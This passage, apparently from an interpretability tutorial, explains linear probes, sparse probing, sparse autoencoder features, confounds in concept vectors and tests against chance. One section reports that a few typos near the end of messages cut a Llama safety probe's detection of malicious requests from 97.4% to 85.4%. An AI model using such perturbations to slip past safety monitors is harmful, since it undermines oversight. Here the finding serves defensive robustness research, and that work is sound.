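Neuron 1 alone has an AUROC of 0.75. Neuron 2 has an AUROC of 0.5, since it has the same values with and without a pigment network. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 removes the effect of the light and separates the photographs perfectly. A logistic-regression probe with a small λ therefore gives the two neurons weights of nearly equal size and opposite sign, although neuron 2 doesn't respond to pigment networks. The difference of means is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only neuron 1 responds to them, but a probe with these weights still has an AUROC of 0.75.

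Statisticians call an input like neuron 2 a suppressor variable, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* analyses a two-input model of the same form. Suppressors are common in real data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model that predicts the disease may still need the patient's age as an input.

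One remedy is to calculate the covariance between each neuron's activation and the probe's output, instead of reading the weights. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses this method, the Haufe transformation, to interpret predictions from brain scans. In the last column of the table above, the covariance is 0.25 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2. When a probe's output matches the labels exactly, as it does here, each covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference of means.

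*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) similarly argues that CAVs from classifiers can diverge from the true concept direction because they also cancel unrelated signals. It proposes "pattern-based" CAVs, which model only the concept's own signal, and reports more accurate directions in older image networks, including on skin-lesion photographs. However, the accuracy of a difference of means still depends on the examples. If most photographs with a pigment network were also brighter, neuron 2 would receive a weight after all.

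A neuron can also have a small weight even though it responds well to the concept. If two neurons always have the same activation, the squared penalty splits the weight evenly between them. An L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, may keep one and drop the other, even though both respond equally well.

### Sparse probing

A sparse probe is a linear probe that can use at most k neurons. Choosing them is difficult because a layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 8 × 10¹⁷ different sets of five. The simplest shortcut is to rank the neurons by their difference of means and take the top k. Another is to train a probe on many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, retrain it, and repeat until k are left.

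In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used both shortcuts and an exact algorithm that can prove it has found the best set when k is small. To save time, they first discarded neurons with a small difference of means. In the example above, this step would discard neuron 2, making the perfect separation impossible to find.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" studies seven models from Pythia, a family of open-weight language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It tests over 100 properties of text in ten groups, including the text's language, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. For every layer, the researchers reduced k, the number of neurons a probe could use, in steps from 256 to 1 and measured F1 on held-out examples.

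Some properties seemed to have a dedicated neuron. In the billion-parameter model, one neuron was active on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages. Other neurons responded to French text. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model increased its prediction error on French by 8% on average and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%.

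Even these neurons were hard to label precisely. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negatives to affect the score much.

Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compound words, using negative examples that contained only one of the two words. Many single neurons separated these examples almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For "social security," the researchers found three such neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Suppose, for example, that each neuron reaches 1 for "social security" and for its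 own set of other phrases, and that these sets don't overlap. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else.

An improvement from k = 1 to k = 3 may also mean that the concept is a union of narrower ones, rather than that neurons overlap in this way. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for different sports that together could identify athletes, although each athlete activates only one. A user can tell the two cases apart by checking which neurons are active together. If one neuron responds to "no X," another to "denies X" and a third to "afebrile," the layer may represent three kinds of negated finding separately. If all three neurons respond to every kind, they are more likely to share the concept.

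Sparse probes can also miss neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe needs only one of them. To find the other, the user can remove the chosen neurons from the candidates and repeat the search.

### Bad rankings that beat good ones

The usual way to test a ranking of neurons is to train a classifier on the top k and measure its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov, in their 2021 study of multilingual BERT, showed that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. Their three ranking methods worked as follows:

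- The linear method trains a linear classifier and ranks neurons by the size of their weights.
- The Gaussian method assumes that each neuron's activations are bell-shaped, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves a classifier based on that assumption.
- The "probeless" method ranks neurons by the difference between their averages for each label, without training a classifier.

Antverg and Belinkov tested 156 configurations, each combining one of nine languages, one of 13 grammatical attributes and one of three layers. In each, they trained both the linear and the Gaussian classifier on seven rankings: the three above, the same three reversed, and a random one.

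The rankings were reasonable, since with a given classifier the top neurons usually did better than random ones, which did better than the bottom ones. But in about half the configurations, the choice of classifier could affect accuracy more than the ranking did. In some, the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear classifier was with its own top-ranked neurons. In others, the Gaussian classifier did so badly that the linear one beat it even when using random or bottom-ranked neurons.

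Memorization explains part of the Gaussian classifier's success. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the classifiers to predict it. Once the classifiers had enough neurons, the linear one always had higher probe selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the arbitrary one. The Gaussian classifier did especially well on parts of speech, where memorizing common words such as pronouns helps a lot. It failed where few or none of the useful neurons had bell-shaped activations.

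A fair comparison therefore uses the same classifier for every ranking. In such comparisons, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons, even when the classifier was linear, and the linear ranking was best for large sets. The probeless ranking usually performed worst.

The order changed when Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model used the neurons. To change a word's label from z to z′, for example from present to past tense, they adjusted each chosen neuron's activation h:

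new h = h + α(q(z′) − q(z))

Here q is the neuron's average for a label, and α runs from 8 for the top-ranked neuron down to 0 for the lowest. They counted a success if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes" for tense. The table gives the success rate in the last layer, with the number of neurons changed, at the point where changing more brought little further gain:

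| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60 neurons) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best at finding a few neurons that encode an attribute, but generally the worst at finding neurons that change the model's predictions. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear and probeless rankings did about equally well, and the Gaussian ranking again did worst.

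However, the intervention may have favoured the probeless ranking, because the probeless method picks the neurons with the largest difference between their averages, and the intervention changes each neuron in proportion to that difference. The linear ranking may have benefited as well, since it usually shared more neurons with the probeless ranking than the Gaussian ranking did. When Antverg and Belinkov set neurons to zero instead, they found no clear differences between the rankings, and in most configurations they could remove 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons without affecting the output. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking's effect on the model can't be inferred from its accuracy, but weaker evidence that the difference of means is the best way to find the neurons a model uses.

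### Features of sparse autoencoders

Another option is to replace neurons with different units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a layer's activations, without concept labels. It converts the activations a into a longer list f, then tries to reconstruct them:

f = σ(W₁(a − b₂) + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂f + b₂

Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is called a feature, and its direction is a column of W₂. Ideally, a concept spread over many neurons will have a single feature. A user can score features on a concept dataset the same way they score neurons, but there may be up to a million features, which makes chance matches more likely.

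In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on sparse autoencoder features makes probes better. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, and recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token. For each task, they trained a logistic-regression probe on the 16 or 128 features whose mean values differed most between the two classes, then compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on the original activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

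The researchers imitated a user who can choose among methods by picking the one with the best validation score for each task, once with feature probes available and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a feature probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and making feature probes available slightly lowered the average test score. Making them available didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French.

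The results also depended on the baseline. On 60 tasks, feature probes that took the maximum over all tokens beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could also combine information from several tokens. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported better results for features on safety-related tasks, but compared them with last-token baselines. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that these studies differ in more than pooling, so their results need not contradict each other.

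Poor results on a language model might mean that its concepts don't correspond to directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removed this uncertainty by testing five types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known directions. None performed perfectly, and their features again made poor probes, so the autoencoders are at least part of the problem.

Kantamneni and colleagues did not compare features with single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did so on the same 113 tasks. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. They counted positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate units, and chose the best layer for each task using the test scores, which inflates the results for both neurons and features. These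 are some of the average AUROCs for the best single unit:

| Model | Neuron | Transcoder feature | Tasks won by neuron / feature / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 87 / 8 / 18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 70 / 18 / 25 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 83 / 13 / 17 |

Neurons also performed better in the other models, and with 4 or 16 units instead of one. The gap may not be larger partly because many features nearly duplicate neurons. In the later layers of most of the models, these features accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. Most of the other features changed when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start, although one type of transcoder also had many stable features that matched no neuron.

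Features did better than single neurons on 1,500 specific word pairs such as "public health." In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the best feature contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for the best neuron. Yet probes on eight neurons had an average AUROC of at least 0.98 in each of the early layers tested. Probes could separate the examples using these neurons even though the neurons responded most strongly to other text, much like the overlapping neurons for "social security." For the same reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that the neurons' success on the 113 tasks doesn't show that they represent those concepts.

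*Beyond SAEs* (2026) addresses the instability with a method that finds features that are more consistent across training runs. Probes on one or five of these features performed close to the best autoencoders on the 113 text tasks and on six image datasets. A user who already has a trained autoencoder for the model can include its features as extra candidates, but the evidence so far doesn't justify training one just to find a single concept.

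### Choosing a neuron, a small set or a direction

The choice of method depends partly on the user's goal. Accuracy matters most for flagging notes that contain negated findings, so a logistic-regression probe on the whole layer is the natural choice. The difference of means is a better starting point for describing the concept's direction or pushing activations along it, because it doesn't include weights that only cancel noise. To learn which parts of the network respond to the concept, the user needs a single neuron or a small set of neurons.

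The number of neurons can come from the data. The user trains sparse probes with increasing k on the discovery set and compares them with a full probe on the tuning set. Suppose the results for negated findings are:

| Neurons used | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (illustrative) | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

A single neuron loses too much performance here. Going from 4 neurons to 16 adds only 0.02, about the standard error with 100 positives and 100 negatives, so four neurons would be a reasonable description. The user should look at each neuron's activations, since one of the four may be a suppressor. The user should also check whether the four respond to the same examples or to different kinds of negated finding. If two random halves of the discovery set give different sets of four, the user can still report that a few neurons suffice, but not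 that these four are special.

If the score keeps rising until the probe uses most of the layer, a direction in activation space is the right unit for the concept. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a case like this in a physics model. A linear probe on all 256 coordinates of a layer predicted large errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no individual autoencoder feature passed the study's tests for that task.

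## How a probe comes to measure something other than its concept

A neuron or direction can separate positive from negative examples very well and still respond to something other than the concept. In skin photographs, for example, it might respond to hairs or to the rulers that doctors place beside a lesion. Accuracy on held-out examples often fails to reveal this, because those examples usually have the same flaw as the rest. The cause may be in the examples, the network, or the way the user reads its activations, and each needs a different remedy.

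### Confounds in the examples

A confound is a feature that occurs with the concept in the dataset and lets a probe succeed without detecting the concept itself. Horses usually stand on grass, so a probe can recognise many photographs of horses by the grass alone.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how far such features can take a probe. They chose 148 kinds of object from Broden and recorded activations in a late layer of ResNet50. For each object, such as a horse, they took these steps:

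1. They trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. They ran this probe on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one.
3. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives.
4. They tested both probes on the same 100 images with horses and 100 without.

The second probe's training data contained no horses. Probes of this kind still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two probes in each pair also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet," two objects that often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44.

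Some of this similarity follows from the method. The false positives are images that score high on the first probe, so a probe trained to recognise them will tend to point the same way. The false positives may also share real features with the concept. A cow has legs and fur much like a horse's, and a probe that responds to legs isn't just responding to the background. The experiment shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without learning the concept, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from confounds.

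The same study proposes three measures that address this more directly. One of them, "hard accuracy", is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds the researchers replaced with random pictures that don't contain the object. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, and that of differences of means fell from 80% to 54%. Probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. No method scored above 61% on hard accuracy, so part of the drop may have occurred because the network handles unnatural-looking images poorly.

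The segmentation score uses the fact that a linear probe's output is a sum over image positions. Each position (h, w) contributes

φ(h, w) = b / HW + Σ v(c, h, w) z(c, h, w)

where the sum runs over the channels c, HW is the number of positions, and v, z and b are the probe's weights, the activations and the constant. The score is the share of the positive contributions that fall inside the object's outline. Ordinary probes scored 0.16 and outline-trained ones 0.23. To interpret such a score, the user should compare it with the share of the image that the object covers, because a probe with evenly spread contributions would score about that much.

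Augmentation robustness measures how much the probe's output changes when an edit leaves the concept in place:

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Here v has length 1 and Δz is the change in the activations. Ordinary probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers flipped the images, removed the colour or added noise, and 0.94 when they changed the background. Even a random direction in a layer with 10,000 activations would score about 0.992, because it would be nearly at right angles to any change. The 0.94 is therefore a sign that the probes responded to backgrounds.

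Maps of the contributions also revealed confounds that nobody had listed in advance. "Car" probes responded to stretches of road, and "building" probes often responded to an upper corner of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Pooling each channel over all positions before training made the corner pattern much less common. It also raised ordinary accuracy from 83% to 85% and hard accuracy from 55% to 57%.

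More training examples improved the ordinary probes but hardly affected the differences of means. If a confound appears in 99 of 100 positives, the one exception barely changes the average. A neuron search that ranks by difference of means has the same weakness, so the user has to balance the confound. For pigment networks, that means adding hairy lesions without a network to the negatives and hairless lesions with a network to the positives.

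### Confounds among the difficult examples

Balancing the counts isn't always enough. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a linear probe can use an irrelevant feature even when the concept's own feature would give perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximize the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. Such a probe uses the irrelevant feature if that feature agrees with the label on the examples closest to the boundary. Logistic regression without regularization approaches the maximum-margin solution when a linear boundary can perfectly separate the training classes.

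Four invented photographs show how this happens:

| Photograph | Network feature | Ruler feature | Distance from boundary, network feature only | Distance from boundary, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint network, ruler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clear network, no ruler | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| No network but uneven skin, no ruler | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| No network and even skin, ruler | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

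Half the photographs in each group contain a ruler, so counting rulers would not reveal the problem. The network feature alone classifies all four photographs correctly, with a smallest distance to the boundary of 1. Giving the ruler equal weight raises that distance to 1.41, the highest possible, so the probe weights the two equally. The difference of means is (4, 0), which gives the ruler no weight. Stronger regularization would help here because it moves a probe towards the difference of means. A large gap between the probe's direction and the difference of means is a reason to look at the examples nearest the boundary.

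Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on RoBERTa, a language model from the same period as BERT. In one, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words like "no," "never" and "nobody," so the researchers used the presence of such words as their concept. They started with a classifier that did not rely on these words. They then trained a probe for the concept, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated both steps many times.

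Removing a concept that the classifier doesn't use should have no effect. But whenever negation words were correlated with contradictions in the probes' training data, the classifier eventually did no better than guessing. The probes had picked up features of contradiction as well as negation, and removing their directions destroyed both. Some researchers treat a drop in accuracy after such a removal as evidence that the model uses the concept, but that conclusion would have been wrong here.

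To measure this kind of failure, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score:

|1 − A / A*|

If photographs with pigment networks usually also contain rulers, A is a pigment-network probe's accuracy on the photographs that contain a network or a ruler but not both. A* is the accuracy of a probe trained only on images without rulers, measured on the same photographs. If A were 0.63 and A* were 0.90, the score would be 0.30. The user has to label the suspected confound to calculate the score, so it can't detect a confound that nobody has thought of.

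### Findings that change with the dataset

Sometimes the whole collection of examples is responsible, rather than one identifiable confound. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, for example, neuron 239 of the scene classifier was labeled "pool table" using photographs from ADE20k and "horse" using photographs from Pascal. The count of 69 changed labels given earlier comes from the study's full list, but the count in its main text is 60.

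Even the full list needs some caution, because it includes two neurons labelled "car" with one collection and "bus" with the other, which are related concepts. Only 7 neurons responded strongly to both of their labels, but that may be an undercount. Eighteen of the neurons had the Pascal labels "airplane," "bus" or "train," and all 18 scored zero for those labels on ADE20k, probably because ADE20k appears to use the names "plane," "autobus" and "railroad train" instead. Some of these 18 may therefore be polysemantic.

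The study then trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each collection. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.087, so they were almost at right angles. For "rock," the similarity was slightly negative.

A low similarity doesn't prove that two CAVs detect different things. If two neurons always have the same activation, one probe might use the first neuron and the other probe the second. Their directions would then be at right angles, but their outputs would be identical. A better test is whether each probe still works on the other's collection.

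Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The researchers recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data. To check the resemblance, they suggest resetting the network's last layer and retraining it on the examples to reproduce the network's original predictions. In their tests, the retrained layer reproduced the predictions for 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier tested on images from the same source as its training data.

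Negatives need extra care when a concept is hard to detect. In the same study, the scene classifier recognised bathrooms more reliably than linear probes recognised showers or bathtubs. A "shower" probe could do fairly well just by recognising bathrooms, so its negatives should include bathrooms without a shower.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar problem in text. They looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one Wikipedia dataset began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a bag or pocket.

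To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction and 14% of random sets. Because random directions did as well as neurons, the patterns were not good evidence that the neurons were meaningful. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

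The researchers suggest three reasons. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which collection most sentences came from, so the highest activations in each collection belonged to different kinds of text. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the few sentences with the highest activations along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Some annotators also found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

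BERT did have some directions with a more general meaning. The researchers divided sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four collections, still far more than expected by chance.

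These "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream, and neurons inside MLP blocks may be more consistent. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that predict a particular next word are less likely to mislead in this way. For each neuron it studied, the most strongly activating texts came from at least two sources. It acknowledges that a neuron's highest activations could still all come from one type of text.

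Someone looking for a neuron that responds to negated findings can rank the neurons separately on radiology reports and discharge summaries and keep only those that rank highly on both. Reading examples from the middle of a neuron's activation range also helps, since the ten highest activations may all come from one unusual group of sentences.

### Concepts entangled in the network

Better examples can remove a confound from the dataset, but they can't separate two concepts that the network itself represents together. *Explaining Explainability* calls a CAV entangled if it also separates the examples of another concept. To study this, the researchers created Elements, a set of computer-drawn images of coloured and textured shapes, and trained networks on three versions of it:

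| Training images | Similarity of the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
| Every combination of colour and shape is equally common | No positive similarity |
| Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| Red and triangles always occur together | Almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities to one another. An object in these images has only one colour, so the CAV for "red" also partly encoded "not blue" and "not green."

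Entanglement can lead to wrong conclusions about which concepts a network uses. A common measure, the TCAV score, is the share of images in a class for which a small step along the CAV raises the network's score for that class. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles," although colour was irrelevant to the class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on red, though red could have had a small influence without causing errors.

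A user can detect entanglement by training CAVs for several related concepts and comparing the similarities between the CAVs with what the concepts' meanings suggest. The user can then test a CAV on examples that contain only one of two entangled concepts. If the layer's activations can't separate those examples, the user can try another layer or describe the finding as a combination of both concepts.

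### Position and layer

A linear probe on a convolutional layer can have a separate weight for every channel at every position. If all the positive examples have stripes on the left, the probe may learn "stripes on the left." To check for this, *Explaining Explainability* calculates the size of the weights at each position:

S(h, w) = √(Σ v(c, h, w)²)

A roughly even map suggests that position doesn't matter much, while high values on one side suggest that it does. Flipping the example images at random can remove a bias towards one side, and pooling over positions prevents the probe from using position directly. Sometimes the user wants to study position itself. In a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left, CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for stripes on the right often scored no better than random CAVs.

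Results also depend on the layer. For two CAVs to have the same effect in different layers, adding v₁ in the earlier layer must always change the later layer by v₂:

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

where f computes the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's activations a. The study proves that this requires f to be a linear function plus one that repeats itself every time a moves by v₁, which is very unlikely in a real network. A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose f replaces negative numbers with zero and v₁ is 1. Moving a from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1, but moving it from −2 to −1 changes nothing, so no single v₂ works for both.

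In practice, CAVs from different layers can lead to contradictory conclusions. The researchers measured agreement with a score that is 1 if the TCAV scores from all layers are on the same side of the value for random CAVs, and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.87 for ResNet50 and 0.84 for Elements, but 14% and 23% of the combinations of concept and class, respectively, scored 0.5 or less, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. In ResNet50, the CAVs for "striped" were over 96% accurate in every layer tested. But the TCAV score in a late layer suggested that stripes make the network more likely to predict "tiger," while the scores in earlier layers suggested no such effect.

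### A melanoma classifier

*Explaining Explainability* applied these checks to a melanoma classifier, a ResNet50 retrained on skin-lesion photographs to an AUROC of 0.91. The researchers used a separate collection in which experts had labelled 12 medical concepts, and added labels for three likely confounds: rulers, dark corners from a circular lens opening, and dark borders. Each CAV used 70 images of its concept.

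Replacing random negatives with images in which experts had labelled the concept "absent" raised the accuracy of the medical CAVs substantially, to between 60% and 75%. The CAVs for the three confounds reached 80% to 90%, probably because the confounds are visually simpler.

But with the "absent" negatives, CAVs with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" (visible blood vessels) had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative similarities with all the other concepts. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

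The researchers suspect that the opposite concepts looked similar because they shared the same negatives. A calculation for differences of means supports this. Let μ₁, μ₂ and μ₀ be the averages for two concepts and their shared negatives, and suppose that all three have length 1 and are at right angles. Then

(μ₁ − μ₀) · (μ₂ − μ₀) = 1

and each difference has length √2, so the cosine similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, although the concepts have nothing in common.

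Another, simpler explanation is that regular and irregular vessels are both vessels, so comparing either with images that contain none will partly produce a CAV for "vessels." To isolate irregularity, the negatives should be images with regular vessels. Likewise, a probe for atypical pigment networks should use typical networks as negatives, rather than lesions with no network.

The medical CAVs would have passed a less careful check, because their TCAV scores were mostly consistent across layers, hardly depended on the negative examples, and linked atypical features to melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The researchers still decided that neither set of CAVs could support a meaningful interpretation, because one set was too inaccurate and the other did not seem to represent the labelled concepts.

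The position maps were more encouraging. The medical CAVs had their largest weights in the centre, where the lesion is, and in earlier layers the CAV for dark corners had its largest weights in the corners. But the CAV for dark borders mainly used the top edge. Flipping the images at random made it more accurate, but its weights remained lopsided, so the network itself may represent the borders unevenly.

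The effect of rulers remained unclear. Results from one layer suggested that a ruler makes a melanoma prediction more likely, but results from a later layer suggested the opposite. The CAVs in these layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to trust one result over the other.

### Typing errors and other changes of form

A probe can also fail because of small changes that don't affect the meaning. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, replaced single letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and compared the activations of three recent language models before and after. At the misspelt word, the list of activations kept about the same length but rotated by an average of 43° to 56°. A rotation of 50° moves the activations by

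2 sin(25°) ≈ 0.85

times their original length. The effect faded quickly and was below 15% of its initial size about ten tokens later.

The researchers then tested a linear probe that detects malicious requests to Llama-3.1-8B by reading the last token of the user's message. They added three or four small errors near the end of each message, such as a typo or a full stop in place of a question mark. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, the share of malicious requests detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so someone who checked only the AUROC could easily miss the problem. Another language model compared the models' answers and judged that they still interpreted nearly all the requests correctly.

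David and colleagues tested several remedies:

| Remedy | Loss of detection with errors near the end (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Train the same probe on text with typing errors | 3.7 |
| Add about 30 fixed tokens after the message and read the last one | 0.6 |
| Combine activations from the whole message | 0.5 or less |

When every second word had a typo, probes that combined activations by giving more weight to certain tokens, or by taking a maximum, lost about 4 points. A probe that averaged over the whole message lost 17, compared with 7 for the probe that read only the last token. Changing the source of the text reduced performance even more than typos did. When the researchers held out an entire dataset for testing, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 before they added any errors.

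Reading a neuron at the last token of a finding, as suggested earlier for negated findings, has the same weakness. If a doctor types "no evidence of pneumonai," the typo is right where the user reads the activation. The user can add common typos to a second copy of the tuning set and compare the neuron's scores at that token and a few tokens later. These remedies worked for probes that combine many activations, but a single neuron may behave differently.

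A probe's score can drop on altered text because the old probe no longer fits or because the model no longer represents the concept clearly. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) separates these possibilities by training and testing new probes on altered versions of true and false statements. It concludes that the models' representations of truth themselves depend on superficial resemblance.

### From symptom to next test

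The table below applies these checks to a search for pigment networks in skin photographs, where hairs and rulers are common distractions. The next section covers random-label controls, which separately test for results that arise by chance.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The score is high overall but drops when all the photographs contain a ruler, or none do | Rulers are more common among the positives | Balance the rulers in both groups and repeat the search |
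| Rulers are balanced, but the probe still responds to them | Rulers go along with the label among the difficult photographs | Count rulers near the probe's boundary and compare the probe with the difference of means |
| A probe trained on false positives does almost as well as the original | The probe responds to hairs or other thin dark lines | Add hairy lesions without a network as hard negatives |
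| The contribution map is bright outside the lesion | The probe uses the background, such as a ruler at the edge | Replace the background and measure the accuracy again |
| The position map is bright on one side | The rulers or lesions are usually on that side | Flip the photographs at random or pool over positions |
| Two clinics' photographs give different top neurons | The clinics differ in their cameras, patients or use of rulers | Test each clinic's neurons on the other's photographs |
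| The CAVs for "pigment network" and "hair" are very similar | The CAVs share negatives, or the network represents the two together | Train them again with separate negatives, then test on photographs with only one of the two |
| The TCAV score for rulers changes direction between layers | The layers represent rulers differently | Repeat the test in more layers, then alter the activations directly |
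| Slight blur or a change in brightness lowers the score | The probe depends on the form of the image | Train a new probe on the altered photographs to see whether the concept is still readable |

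## Testing a neuron finding against chance

Even a dataset without confounds can lead to false discoveries, because a network has so many neurons that some will separate a small set of positives from the negatives by luck. GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, but it has 36,864 MLP neurons, with 3,072 in each of its 12 layers.

### How many neurons succeed by luck

Suppose a neuron's activations have nothing to do with the concept. If the user ranks the examples by activation, every pattern of positives and negatives is equally likely, and only one pattern has all the positives on top. Among N such neurons, the expected number that separate the examples perfectly is

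N / C(n₊ + n₋, n₊)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 8 positives and 8 negatives there are C(16, 8) = 12,870 patterns, so about 36,864 / 12,870 ≈ 2.9 neurons in GPT-2 small would get a perfect score by luck. Larger models need more examples:

| Positives and negatives | Lucky neurons in GPT-2 small | Lucky neurons in Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 2.9 | 18.6 |
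| 10 and 10 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 12 and 12 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The formula assumes that the examples are unrelated and that no two produce the same activation. It doesn't require the neurons to be independent, but if they are, the chance that GPT-2 small has at least one lucky neuron is 94% with 8 examples of each kind and 18% with 10 of each.

With matched pairs, an unrelated neuron has a 1/2ⁿ probability of activating more strongly on the positive member of all n pairs. Among 36,864 neurons, the expected number that do so by chance is 36,864 / 256 = 144 with 8 pairs and 0.04 with 20 pairs.

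Larger datasets make perfect scores by luck very unlikely, but a lucky neuron can still have a respectable AUROC. The AUROC of an unrelated neuron follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution around 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋))

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the standard deviation of AUROC under chance is 0.058. If the 36,864 neurons are independent, the highest AUROC among them has an even chance of being more than 4.12 standard deviations above 0.5, so a typical best AUROC under chance is 0.5 + 4.12 × 0.058 ≈ 0.74.

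A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the neuron has nothing to do with the concept. The usual cutoff is 0.05. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) points out, m tests of unrelated quantities will produce about 0.05m false positives at that cutoff, or 3 in 60 tests. At that rate, testing every neuron in GPT-2 small would produce about 1,843 false positives.

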